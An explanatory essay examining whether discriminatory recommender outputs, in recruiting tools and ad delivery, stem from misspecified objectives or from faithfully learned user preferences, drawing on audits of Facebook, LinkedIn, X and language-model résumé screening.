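# Discriminatory recommendations: misspecified objective or faithfully learned user preference?

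## How a recommender comes to treat groups differently

A recommender system is software that picks items for a particular person from a collection too large to look through, and ranks them. The items may be posts, songs, products or job advertisements, or they may be people, as when a recruiter receives a list of job candidates. Most recommenders personalise the order based on what the person receiving the list has clicked, bought or liked before. Few people read far down a list, so the order has a good deal of influence on who gets an interview and whose song finds listeners.

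Some recommenders show one group of people or sellers far less than another. Sometimes the cause is a bug. In harder cases, the software does what its builders trained it to do, and the gap still appears. The builders may have trained it towards the wrong objective, or it may have accurately learned a preference that its users hold. These two causes call for different fixes, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a recommender produces its list.

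### One pass through the system

The For You feed of X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because the company has published much of the code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version from the finished timeline back to its sources. When a user opens the feed, the software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the software uses models of the user's interests to find the rest among accounts the user doesn't follow. All other posts on the platform are excluded before ranking starts. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts older than 48 hours.

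For each post that remains, a machine-learning model predicts how likely this user is to respond in each of several ways. The 2025 model produces 15 such probabilities. X (2026), in the notes to its May release, lists likes, replies, reposts, clicks and follows among the predicted responses, along with unfriendly ones such as muting, blocking and reporting. The software turns these forecasts into one number by multiplying each probability by a weight and adding up the results:

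S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here each p is the predicted probability of one kind of response, and each w is the weight X gives that response. Blocking and reporting carry negative weights. After a few adjustments, such as lowering the scores of posts by an author who would otherwise appear repeatedly, the software sorts the posts by score and sends the top ones to the user.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish predicting, which is forecasting, from weighting, which is a judgment that the platform makes. In the 2023 version of X's feed, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5; in August 2026 X published new weights, with the reply down to 5. Such a change can reverse the order of two posts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the model gives post A a 2% chance of a reply, 1% of a repost and 10% of a like, and gives post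 B 0.5%, 3% and 30%. With the 2023 weights, A scores 0.33 and B about 0.25, so A comes first. If only the reply weight changes, to 5, A scores 0.16 and B about 0.21, so B comes first even though no user has changed their behaviour.

Outsiders often cannot check how a recommender weights the responses it predicts. In the 2025 code that Bekavac and Mayer examined, all 30 ranking weights had a default value of zero because X set the working values elsewhere. The code showed which responses the system predicted, but not how it weighted them.

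The platform logs what the user did with the list and uses the log to train the next version of the model. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, describes a loop in which users produce data, engineers fit a model to the data, and the model's lists then influence what users do next. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average difference between its predictions and the recorded responses. The platform wants accurate predictions for every pairing of a user with an item, but it has records for only some pairings, and its own earlier lists helped determine which. If a user never saw a post, the absence of a click is not evidence of dislike, though a careless training procedure will count it as such.

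A gap between two groups can open at any point in this process. One group's items may never become candidates. The model may predict responses to them less accurately, or the weights may favour a kind of response they seldom get. Sorting then magnifies any difference, because a screen that fits ten items leaves out the eleventh, however close its score. The feedback loop can preserve the gap from one version of the model to the next, and sometimes widen it.

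### Objectives, proxies and exposure

The *objective* of a recommender is the quantity that its builders train it to predict and rank by, such as expected clicks, expected purchases or X's weighted sum. An objective has to consist of things a computer can record, and what people want from a recommender is usually harder to record, so builders use a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what they care about. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) describes how builders usually move from a broad value, such as usefulness, to a goal that fits the application, such as varied music suggestions, and then to a metric that stands in for the goal. Each step can leave out part of the one before it.

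LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters is a good example of a recommender judged by a proxy. *Towards Deep and Representation Learning for Talent Search at LinkedIn* (2018) defines an "inMail Accept" as a candidate's positive reply to a recruiter's message. LinkedIn built its key business metric for the product on these events, and its researchers judged a ranking by the fraction of top-ranked candidates who received a message and accepted it. This proxy is thoughtful because it requires interest on both sides. But an accepted message is still some way short of a hire, let alone a good hire, and a ranking could do well on this measure while showing hardly any women.

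*Exposure* is how often and how prominently an item or person appears in the lists users receive. Two candidates may each appear in a hundred searches but have very different exposure if one is usually at the top of the first page and the other at the bottom of the fifth.

A *misspecified objective* leaves out or misstates something its designer wanted, so that optimising it well gives an unwanted result. A model that predicts clicks badly has a different fault, which more data or better engineering may fix. When the objective is misspecified, better engineering only produces the unwanted result more reliably. The definition also depends on what the designer wanted. A designer who never cared about equal exposure has not misspecified the objective by leaving it out, even if others object to the outcome.

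### Who has a stake in the list

Research on recommenders has mostly focused on whether the person who receives the list is satisfied. Burke and colleagues also consider providers, who make or stand behind the items; the organisation that runs the system; and third parties, who don't use the system but have an interest in what it does. Their example of a third party is a government agency that enforces non-discrimination in hiring, whose requirements may legally bind the platform. They also include people whom recommendations reach through someone else, such as children who receive books that a recommender suggested to their teacher.

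A person's role can change from one platform to another. A job seeker is one of the listed items on a site where recruiters search for staff, but receives the list on a job board, where employers are the providers. A recruitment agency complicates these roles further. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) treats job seekers, hiring companies, recruiters and the agency itself as separate parties with different needs, and warns that a system optimised for one of them may harm the others.

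The interests of a recommender's users and the people it recommends can conflict. Robin Burke, a computer scientist who works on fairness in recommendation, discusses an example in *Personalization, Fairness and Post-Userism*. Any number of listeners can play the same song without using it up, but a strong job candidate may be on the market only briefly. A recruiter therefore benefits when few rivals see that candidate, while the candidate would presumably prefer that the rivals did too.

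A platform's own interests can shape its recommendations. Burke and colleagues describe a simulated recommender designed to maximise profit. When it can recommend only items with a predicted rating above 4.9, users get what they like, but there is little room to favour profitable items. Lowering the threshold to 3.0 leaves plenty of room, but users reject many of the suggestions. Profit peaks at a threshold of 4.5, so the most profitable list differs somewhat from the one users would like best. They also note that Spotify says commercial considerations, including the cost of content, may in some cases influence its recommendations.

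A musician may care about gaining new fans, which neither the listener's satisfaction nor the platform's profit captures. Burke and colleagues suggest a rough measure of this. They count the people outside the artist's existing audience who were recommended one of the artist's songs and played it to the end, then divide by the size of the existing audience. A recommender could please every listener and still score close to zero by recommending the artist only to existing fans.

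### When unequal exposure is discriminatory

A ranking places some posts above others by design. X's 48-hour rule excludes all older posts. X's 2023 code also favoured authors with the blue checkmark, which comes with a paid subscription. According to Bekavac and Mayer, it multiplied these authors' scores by four for viewers who followed them and by two for everyone else. One can object to the sale of reach, but anti-discrimination law does not protect subscribers or non-subscribers as groups.

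A gap in recommendations is suspect when it falls along a characteristic that the law protects, such as sex, ethnicity, religion or disability. The stakes also matter, since a place on a recruiter's list can lead to a livelihood, as does whether the gap is justified. If a hospital searches for midwives with ten years' experience and most of the people who qualify are women, that requirement alone may explain a mostly female list. It no longer explains the gap if equally qualified men keep appearing on the fifth page.

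Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination is applying a neutral-looking rule or system that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. US law has a similar concept called disparate impact.

A recommender can come close to direct discrimination without anyone intending harm. Peter Kuhn, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reports an experiment on the jobs that a platform recommended to men and to women. The women's jobs advertised lower wages, asked for less experience and came from smaller firms, and the language of their advertisements was more stereotypically female by 0.58 standard deviations. Kuhn traces these gaps mainly to matching algorithms that took the worker's declared gender as a direct input. Behaviour-based methods and recruiters' reactions to résumés contributed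 little. Skewed recommendations therefore do not always originate in someone's clicks, though some plausibly do, and those are harder to judge.

### Burke's recruiter

Burke's essay describes a hypothetical recruiter who uses a site such as LinkedIn or XING to find candidates. The recruiter's ordinary interactions with the site, such as opening profiles or sending messages, happen to form a pattern that disadvantages women. The recommender fits its predictions to that pattern, and its lists fill disproportionately with men. The recruiter now sees mainly men, so most of the next interactions also involve men, and the system treats these as further evidence of interest in male candidates. The recruiter may not know this is happening. The same effect could occur without a data field for gender if the recommender builds its profile from job titles, former employers or hobbies that men list more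 often.

Burke's case is invented, but some real recruiting tools do adapt to the individual recruiter. *In-Session Personalization for Talent Search* (Geyik, Dialani and colleagues, 2018) proposed a model for LinkedIn that revises its candidate recommendations at each step of a search. It sorts the candidates for a position into clusters, tries out different clusters, and moves towards the ones the recruiter responds well to. LinkedIn has since introduced Hiring Assistant, an AI agent for recruiters, which ERE Weekly, a recruiting newsletter, says became generally available in September 2025. SHRM's *LinkedIn Debuts AI Agent to Streamline Recruiting Tasks* reports the company's statement that feedback from hirers will help the agent to "continuously learn each recruiter's preferences". None of these accounts reports that the tools show fewer women, but they do establish that the kind of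 adaptive list in Burke's story is an ordinary commercial feature.

Burke points out that the recruiter's list looks like a success by the standard of pure personalisation, because the system gets better and better at meeting the preference the user has indicated. If the objective is expected clicks, the predictions are accurate and the platform's metrics improve. Burke still regards the outcome as highly undesirable, and holds that a system that merely passes on the bias in its input becomes part of the unfairness.

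The story doesn't explain why the recruiter interacted more with men at first. The recruiter may prefer men, and might say so if pressed. Or the first list may have had men at the top for some unrelated reason, and the recruiter, being busy, started there. The log could look the same in both cases. Either way, the women on the site have lost exposure, the employer may have missed its best applicant, and a regulator might see a breach of the law where the platform sees a satisfied user. Has anything failed here, and if so, by whose standard?

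## When a discriminatory outcome counts as an optimisation failure

A recommender's output can only be called a failure relative to a standard it should have met. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes the goal as aligning recommendations with the aims of users, system designers and society as a whole. That works well enough when those aims agree, but in the case of Burke's recruiter they may not. Whether the output is a failure then depends on which of four standards one applies: the objective as written, what users would want on reflection, what the designer intended, or a legal or moral norm that binds both designer and users.

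### The four standards

The narrowest standard for failure is the objective as written. A recommender meant to maximise expected clicks fails if it predicts clicks badly, or if its sorting misses a list that would have drawn more clicks. By this standard, a list of nine men and one woman is not a failure as long as the recruiter clicks as predicted. Engineers can check for failures against the click log, but they can't use this standard to criticise the objective itself.

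One can instead judge a recommender by users' *considered preferences*, meaning what they would want after deliberation. These may differ from their *expressed preferences*, which they show through clicks, choices, ratings or filters. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel similarly distinguishes the preferences that behaviour reveals from those a person would have if rational and informed. He points out that any behaviour is consistent with many different goals, so an observer has to assume something about how rational people are before inferring what they want. If the top profiles are men's, a recruiter who keeps opening them may prefer men or may be in a hurry. If the recommender mistakes the hurry for a preference for men, it has failed by this standard. Nobody can observe a considered preference, so researchers can only estimate it by correcting observed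 behaviour, and someone has to choose how to correct it.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) describes misspecification in the strict sense, as a gap between what the designer intended and what was implemented. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) proposes a slightly different test, that an objective is misspecified when the resulting behaviour doesn't meet its designer's expectations. Expectations may be easier to document than intentions. For example, a designer who told the board to expect balanced lists has left a record that others can check against the actual lists.

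The remaining standard is a norm that holds whatever the designer or the users want. Gabriel notes that people can form intentions to do unethical things, and that some preferences are malicious or are about how other people should live. The people affected by such preferences would not count satisfying them as a success. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a proposal for building such a norm into a personalised system, called "personalisation within bounds". Users may adapt the system to their liking as long as they don't contravene certain community values or rules. A recruiting tool built this way could learn that a recruiter prefers candidates from small firms, but not that the recruiter prefers men. People will disagree about where the bounds should lie, and the law settles only part of that disagreement.

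### Where the idea of a wrong objective comes from

Much of the vocabulary for comparing an objective with its designer's intentions comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The paper defines an accident as a situation in which a designer had an objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. By this definition, an outcome is an accident only if the designer had something else in mind.

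They then sort accidents by where the process went wrong. The designer may have written the wrong objective, so that maximising it does harm even with perfect learning and infinite data. The designer may instead know the right objective but lack the resources to evaluate it often. Even with the right objective, the system may behave badly because it learned from too little or poorly chosen data.

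Amodei and colleagues illustrate a wrong objective with a robot that gets a reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the objective covers only the box and so "implicitly expresses indifference" to everything else. They add that the robot may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage at its task. The same thing can happen in a ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the candidates on a recruiting site are women, and that a model gives every man a 5.1% chance of a click and every woman 5.0%. Ranking by expected clicks puts all the men above all the women, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points keeps every woman off a first screen of ten candidates.

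A model that has little data on women candidates can produce a discriminatory list even when its objective is right. "Optimisation failure" can therefore mean either that the objective was wrong or that the system optimised it badly.

Amodei and colleagues listed fairness among the important problems their paper would not address, and they thought that systems which simply output a recommendation to a human user typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm. Two years later, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) described fairness and bias in machine learning as "fundamentally alignment problems" in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They also extended the group whose values count beyond the designer to the user and others the system affects.

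### Three designers and one outcome

Imagine three companies that run the same recruiting software. It ranks candidates by the predicted chance that they will reply to a recruiter's message. Half of the qualified candidates are women, but at each company women receive only 20% of the exposure. The companies differ only in what their designers wanted:

- The forgetful designer wanted equal exposure, assumed that accurate matching would produce it, and never wrote a term for it.
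- The indifferent designer never cared how exposure was divided.
- The partisan designer wanted men at the top, and noticed that ranking by expected replies would put them there.

If the predictions are accurate, none of the three systems fails by its written objective. Whether they fail recruiters' considered preferences depends on the recruiters, not on the designers' states of mind. Only the forgetful designer has a misspecified objective in the strict sense. The indifferent designer's objective correctly reflects their indifference to equal exposure, and the partisan designer's objective produces the outcome they wanted.

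The women at the second and third companies also seem to have a complaint, since they lost the same interviews as the women at the first. A system can discriminate indirectly whether or not its designer intended a different result. The partisan designer also did something worse than neglect by choosing a neutral-looking rule because of whom it would exclude. The outcomes at both companies may be wrong by a norm that binds the companies, even though neither outcome is an accident.

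Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an objective to a contract, which offers a way to think about the indifferent designer. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't need to include a term saying that the buyer needn't pay for rotten peas, because law and custom supply it. On this view an objective also has implied terms, and "do not shut out half the qualified candidates" might be one of them, whether or not the designer thought of it.

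I find the comparison less helpful for the partisan designer, who would have refused the term if anyone had proposed it.

 A norm that reaches this designer has to bind without their consent, as a minimum wage binds an employer who would rather pay less.

Real designers seldom fit one of these three types exactly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list reasons why contracts leave things out, and most of them also apply to designing objectives. A designer may fail to foresee a situation, may judge that covering it would cost too much, may lack a technique for encoding it, or may plan to add it later. A company that wanted equal exposure but doesn't record its candidates' gender has omitted a value from the objective, and so has a company that had the data but decided the work could wait. But the decision to wait is some evidence of how much the value mattered to the second company, and after several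 years of waiting, the forgetful designer is hard to distinguish from the indifferent one.

### Did the designer already hold the value?

The forgetful designer's case is clear because what they wanted is part of the story. In practice, a designer often sees a skewed list, dislikes it, and only then says that the system was supposed to treat people equally. In the cases Stray and colleagues studied, designers of large recommenders commonly first noticed a bad outcome, such as clickbait, then defined it, worked out how to measure it, and adjusted the system. Did these designers hold the value all along, or did they acquire it when they saw the result?

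Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the value as something the designer had all along. In their example an engineer, Alice, writes an objective for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. She never thinks of lava, so her objective has no penalty for it, and when the robot meets lava it drives straight in. The researchers regard the objective she wrote as evidence of what she wants rather than as its definition. They model the evidence like this:

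P(written objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × V)

V measures how well the robot behaves in the training environment, judged by the true objective, when it follows the written one. β is how competent a designer Alice is assumed to be. Since the training environment contained no lava, V is the same whether the true objective penalises lava or ignores it. The robot can't tell from the written objective which is the case, so a cautious robot avoids the lava.

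The same reasoning applies to a designer who tested a recommender only on data in which recruiters responded equally to men and women. On that data, the recommender would have given men and women equal exposure with or without a term for it in the objective, so the missing term isn't evidence of whether the designer cared about equal exposure. In the experiments, the researchers stipulated that the true objective penalises lava, which is a safe assumption because hardly anyone wants to lose a robot. Equal exposure is more contentious, and a designer who was indifferent to it would have written the same objective.

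*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes a related assumption, that people could in principle specify their own preferences if they had enough time. A small study, *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), gives some reason to doubt this. Shankar and colleagues watched nine people grade a language model's output against criteria they had set themselves. Some had held unspoken criteria from the start, but participants also added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and reinterpreted old ones to fit what the model produced. Two began by rejecting any answer that listed something other than a proper noun, and ended up requiring only that most entries be proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria.

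These participants were extracting names from tweets, a very different task from hiring, but the fact that they relaxed their criterion should worry anyone who relies on a designer's later account. Seeing an outcome can lower a designer's standard as well as reveal it. A designer who would have insisted on 50% women before launch may see a list with 20% and decide that 30% would be fine.

A reasonable test of whether the objective was misspecified from the start is whether the designer would have objected to the result if shown it before launch. Documents from the time, such as a product brief or a company policy on equal treatment, are better evidence of this than the designer's memory. If the designer objects because of a value they adopted only after launch, the objective was not misspecified when they wrote it, but it becomes misspecified if they keep it. The answer therefore matters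 mostly for assigning blame for the past and makes little difference to whether the objective needs changing now.

### Splitting the gap

A single outcome can fall short of several standards at once, by different amounts. A simple piece of accounting makes this easier to see. It is an illustration, not an established measure. For the disadvantaged group's share of exposure, in percent, let

- D be the share that the designer's values require;
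- U be the share that users' considered preferences would give;
- C be the share that users' behaviour gives under *neutral exposure*, where the platform shows items at random or equally, so that its earlier rankings don't shape the responses;
- E be the share that the system delivers.

Then

D − E = (D − U) + (U − C) + (C − E)

The identity always holds because U and C cancel out. D − U is the disagreement between designer and users. U − C is the extent to which users' choices understate what they would want on reflection. C − E is the *system-added skew*, the part of the gap that goes beyond users' own choices.

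Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, gives reasons to expect the last two terms to matter. She argues that recommenders learn mainly from quick, reactive behaviour, because it is frequent and easy to predict, and that feedback loops can turn small initial biases into large inequalities between groups. Her paper is a theoretical argument about social media and doesn't measure either term for recruiters.

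Suppose that the designer wants women to receive 50% of the exposure and the system gives them 20%. The gap is 30 points, but it can arise in very different ways:

| Case | D | U | C | E | Disagreement (D − U) | Misreporting (U − C) | System-added skew (C − E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the system | 50 | 45 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Mostly disagreement | 50 | 22 | 21 | 20 | 28 | 1 | 1 |
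| Mostly misreporting | 50 | 49 | 22 | 20 | 1 | 27 | 2 |

When the system causes most of the gap, recruiters who saw men and women equally often would give women 40% of their attention, and the ranking cuts that to 20%. When disagreement causes most of it, recruiters want almost exactly what they get, even after thinking it over. When misreporting causes most of it, they would like nearly equal lists but click as if they didn't, perhaps because they are rushed or fall back on a stereotype. The click log could look much the same in all three cases, though each needs a different repair.

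In every row, the designer wanted 50% but the objective included nothing to secure it, so the objective omitted a value. In the disagreement case, the system also learned users' preferences faithfully, since the delivered share is within two points of what users would want on reflection. Both claims can be true, though they are often offered as rival explanations, because the first compares the objective with the designer's values and the second compares the lists with users' preferences. A platform therefore can't show that its objective was right by proving its system faithful to users, nor can a critic show that users were badly served by proving that the objective omitted something.

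The misreporting case also shows that "faithfully" is ambiguous, since the system matches what recruiters do to within two points but differs from what they would want by 29 points.

### An older classification of bias

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias by its origin. They called a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. All three recruiting companies may have biased systems by this definition, because it doesn't depend on what the designer intended.

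*Pre-existing bias* comes from attitudes and institutions that existed before the system. *Technical bias* comes from technical limits or design choices. One example is an airline booking system whose screen can't show every flight at once, so the ranking determines which airlines travel agents see first. *Emergent bias* appears only once people use the system, for instance because the users differ from those the designer expected. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) uses the same three types and adds that biases can grow when a system updates itself on responses such as clicks and likes.

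Friedman and Nissenbaum's types of bias only partly match the terms of the accounting. Recruiters' pre-existing prejudice can enter through U, if they would stand by it, or through the gap between U and C, if they wouldn't. Skew added by the system may be technical, as when a short screen cuts off candidates with slightly lower scores, or emergent, as when a feedback loop widens the difference after launch. Their classification is more useful for tracing where a bias came from. But before calling a result a failure, one needs to know whose wishes it departs from, and the accounting is more useful for working that out.

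### What the numbers leave out

Any of the three terms can be negative. Suppose that D is 50, U is 40, C is 50 and E is 20. Recruiters then click on more women than they would choose on reflection, so misreporting contributes −10 points, disagreement 10 and the system 30. The system's contribution equals the whole gap, but only because the other two terms cancel out. The total can mislead even more when the designer is partisan. If that designer wants women to have 20% of the exposure, while U is 45, C is 40 and E is still 20, the terms are −25, 5 and 20, and the total gap is zero. The designer gets the intended result, but the system still gives women half the exposure that recruiters' own choices would. One could replace D with the share that a norm requires, though anti-discrimination law doesn't usually specify a single percentage.

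U is the least reliable of the four numbers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, which suggests that a survey may partly create the answer it records. The system may also have shaped U. Lerman notes that exposure to algorithms may change people's values, and Gabriel makes a related point about people who want less because they have adapted to having little.

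This could change the figures in the case where the system causes most of the gap. After several years of seeing mostly men, recruiters might come to believe that good candidates are usually men. U could then fall from 45 to 22 and C from 40 to 21, while women's exposure stays at 20%. These figures would be identical to those of the disagreement case. The skew that the system once added would now show up as the users' sincere preference, and a single measurement could not distinguish the two cases.

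## A value the designer never encoded

At the three imagined recruiting companies, women received a fifth of the exposure although the objective had no term for sex. This can happen because an optimiser uses any information that raises its score, and much of that information differs between groups. The price of an advertising slot, a person's home town and the picture in an advertisement can all help predict clicks or costs, and can all vary with sex or ethnicity.

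### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Deleting the field that records a person's sex would probably have helped on the job platform in Kuhn's experiment, where the matching algorithms used declared gender directly. But a model can often infer part of the deleted information from the remaining fields. Researchers call the fields that make this possible proxies for the protected attribute, which is a different use of the word from proxies for a designer's goals.

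An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Half the candidates on a site are women, and 40% of the women and 10% of the men have a career break on their résumés. Recruiters click on 6% of the men they see and 4% of the women, and pay no attention to career breaks. An engineer deletes sex from the data and retrains the model, which now has only the career break to go on:

P(click | break) = P(click | woman) × P(woman | break) + P(click | man) × P(man | break)

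Women make up 80% of the candidates with a career break, so the model predicts a click rate of 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 6% = 4.4% for that group. They make up 40% of those without a break, for whom the prediction is 5.2%, so the model ranks everyone without a break above everyone with one. Deleting the sex field has helped, because a model given each candidate's sex would have ranked every man above every woman. But women fill only about 40% of the top places, and men with a career break now rank lower because of the break, which no recruiter minds. With more proxies, the model can predict sex more accurately, and deletion helps less.

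Real platforms have many proxies for traits such as gender and race. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Meta built to even out who sees housing, job and credit advertisements. For each person who might see an ad, the part that adjusts the bids receives only a numerical summary, which doesn't state the person's gender or race. The adjusted bids still bring the audience closer to the intended mix, which would be hard if the summary contained no information about those traits.

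### The price of women's attention

Much of the field evidence on values the designer never encoded comes from advertising, because researchers can buy ads like any customer and check who received them. An ad platform is also a recommender. It fills each slot on a person's screen by holding an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. Facebook ranks the ads by the advertiser's bid, how likely people are to respond, and the ad's estimated quality.

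Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, tested how such a system would deliver a gender-neutral ad. They worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) to run the same ad on Facebook in 191 countries, aimed at men and women over 18. The website offered at most $0.20 per click, then raised its offer to as much as $0.60 in 29 countries where too few people had seen the ad.

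Men received about 2.53 million views and women about 1.98 million, so men received 28% more. The gap was smallest at ages 18 to 24, where men received 15% more views, and largest at ages 35 to 44, where they received 45% more.

The women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than the men did, at 0.167% against 0.131%, so the algorithm had probably not learned that women would not click. Women were not scarce on Facebook either, and were more active there than men. Lambrecht and Tucker also checked whether the algorithm might have absorbed local attitudes to women's work, but the gap between the numbers of men and women reached was no larger in countries that scored lower on World Bank measures of women's education, employment and equality.

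The remaining explanation was price. The bids Facebook suggested to advertisers averaged about 5 cents more for women than for men, with the difference concentrated between ages 25 and 44. This is consistent with the website paying about 12 cents per click for either sex, because it had set the same maximum bid for both. It won the cheaper auctions for women and lost the more expensive ones, which don't appear in the average.

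In a simplified auction, an ad can be outbid for the people most likely to click on it. At $0.20 per click and the click rates above, the careers ad earns the website about 33 cents per thousand views by women and 26 cents per thousand by men. If a shop bids 40 cents per thousand views by women and 20 cents per thousand by men, its ad would be shown to the women and the careers ad to the men. A shop might well bid this way. In data from a separate online retailer, Lambrecht and Tucker found that women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men who did to put something in their shopping cart.

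Men could have seen more job information than women without anyone intending it. The shop wanted customers, the website's owners wanted a mixed audience, and the platform's objective had no term for the gender mix. Lambrecht and Tucker point out that publishing the code would not have helped a regulator much, because an inspector would have found an algorithm that keeps advertisers' costs down.

They call their evidence for the price explanation suggestive rather than conclusive, since they could not see inside the auctions. Women's click rate may overstate how often women in general would have clicked, because Facebook chose which women saw the ad and may have chosen those most likely to be interested. In smaller American tests, women also received fewer views than men on Google's display network, Twitter and Instagram. Unlike on the other platforms, men on Instagram clicked more often than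 women (0.59% against 0.27%), so users' responses there may have added to the effect of price.

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) later tested the role of money more directly in *Discrimination through optimization*. They ran identical Facebook ads targeted at the same audience, with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The people who saw the ad were over 55% men with the smallest budgets and under 45% men with the largest. An advertiser who spends less can therefore reach a more male audience without choosing to.

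### Images that only software could read

Price can't explain every skew. Ali and colleagues ran a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad with the same budget, aimed at the same kind of audience. More than 75% of the people who saw the bodybuilding ad were men, and more than 90% of those who saw the cosmetics ad were women. They then removed the headline, text and image and put them back one at a time. With only a link and a blank image, the audience was 48% men for the bodybuilding ad and 40% for the cosmetics ad. Adding the words changed little, but adding the pictures brought back most of the skew.

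The skew was there from the start of each run, before Facebook could have learned much from responses, so users probably didn't cause it by ignoring pictures that didn't appeal to them. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

To test whether Facebook's software was analyzing the pictures in ads, the researchers used pictures that people couldn't see. They took five photographs that would stereotypically interest men and five that would stereotypically interest women, and made each one 98% transparent. Users saw only white squares, but the image data was still in the file. When the ads could go to any adult in the United States, the "masculine" images reached an audience that was about 60% men and the "feminine" ones an audience that was about 45%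 men. The researchers couldn't distinguish these results from those for the visible versions. Users couldn't have reacted to differences they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and chosen the audiences accordingly.

This rules out users' responses to these particular ads, but it doesn't show where the software learned to associate some pictures with men. It may have learned this from millions of earlier clicks on similar pictures. If so, it was applying a pattern in past behaviour to a new ad, and the pattern may have been accurate. The invisible images also can't show whether such behaviour reflects what people want.

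The researchers then advertised eleven kinds of job at the same time, with the same target audience and bidding strategy. Every ad faced the same rival advertisers, so competition alone could not make their audiences differ. Facebook showed the lumber-industry ads to an audience that was over 90% men and, by the researchers' estimate, over 70% white. The audience for the supermarket cashier ads was 85% women, and the audience for the taxi ads was about 75% Black. Facebook doesn't report race, so the researchers estimated it by targeting Black voters in some parts of North Carolina and white voters in others, then checking where the ads appeared. About 10% of the views came from outside these areas.

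### Equal qualifications

Facebook could have replied that a job ad should go to people who can do the job. If more men than women in the target audience have experience with a chainsaw, showing a lumberjack ad mostly to men might reflect qualifications. US employment law allows an advertiser to prefer people with a qualification the job requires.

In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) designed an experiment to test this defence. They advertised pairs of jobs that needed similar qualifications but were at employers whose workforces had very different gender ratios. The first pair was delivery jobs at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and Instacart, where more than half were women. The second was software jobs at Netflix, where women held 35% of technical jobs, and Nvidia, where they held perhaps 14%. The third was sales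 jobs at a jeweller and a car dealership.

Both ads in a pair ran at the same time, for the same audience, so a difference in qualifications could not explain why one reached more women than the other. On Facebook, the share of women differed significantly in all three trials of every pair. The differences matched the existing workforces, with more women seeing the Instacart ad and more men seeing the Domino's ad. When the researchers ran the same pairs on LinkedIn, only one of nine trials showed a significant difference, and that one was barely significant. The LinkedIn result is less certain because the researchers inferred gender from location, and LinkedIn hid the locations of 31% to 43% of recipients.

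The researchers first asked Facebook to show these ads to people likely to act on them, then switched to an option meant to reach as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but for each pair at least two of the three trials still showed a significant difference. The advertiser's choice of objective may therefore have made the skew worse, but it was not the only cause.

This experiment controls for qualifications but not for interest. A woman may be equally able to deliver pizza and groceries but prefer delivering groceries. If Facebook's predictions reflected such differences in interest, it might have gained clicks by showing the two ads to different audiences. The results weaken the defence that Facebook was sending ads to people qualified for the jobs, but they don't show whether it was sending them to people interested in the jobs.

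Platforms change their systems often, so these studies may not describe current ones. In the more recent *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that used Google Search ads to tell people about help for small businesses. Women owned fewer businesses than men in the state, and the agency wanted the ads to reach equal numbers of men and women. In campaigns from April to November 2024, Google's delivery skewed towards users it labelled male. This measurement depends on Google's labels, which some users lack. Those users are more likely to be poor or non-binary, so an audit that ignores them may miss some of the people the ads fail to reach.

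### A recommender with no click history

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT can also act as a recommender when an employer asks it to assess applicants. It learned mainly by predicting the next words in a vast collection of text, and it can rank applicants for a recruiter without any record of that recruiter's clicks. In that case, any difference in how it treats two groups must come from a source other than those clicks.

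*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by giving models résumés that were identical except for the name, which signaled the candidate's gender. The models were then asked hiring questions, including how qualified the candidate was. Their recommendations differed with the gender of the name. Since nothing else in the résumés differed, the models must have responded to associations they had learned for those names in training.

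Text is a likely source of these associations, because much writing about work treats men and women differently. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) audited open-source language models using 332,044 real job ads from India and notes that about 2% of ads on the source site explicitly preferred one gender. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a study of roughly a million job ads that found gendered language in titles and descriptions. A model that learned to predict such text would also learn which jobs are associated with each sex. But companies also adjust their models after training them on text, often using people's ratings of the answers. A résumé test can't separate the effects of these two stages, so text is a plausible but unproven source.

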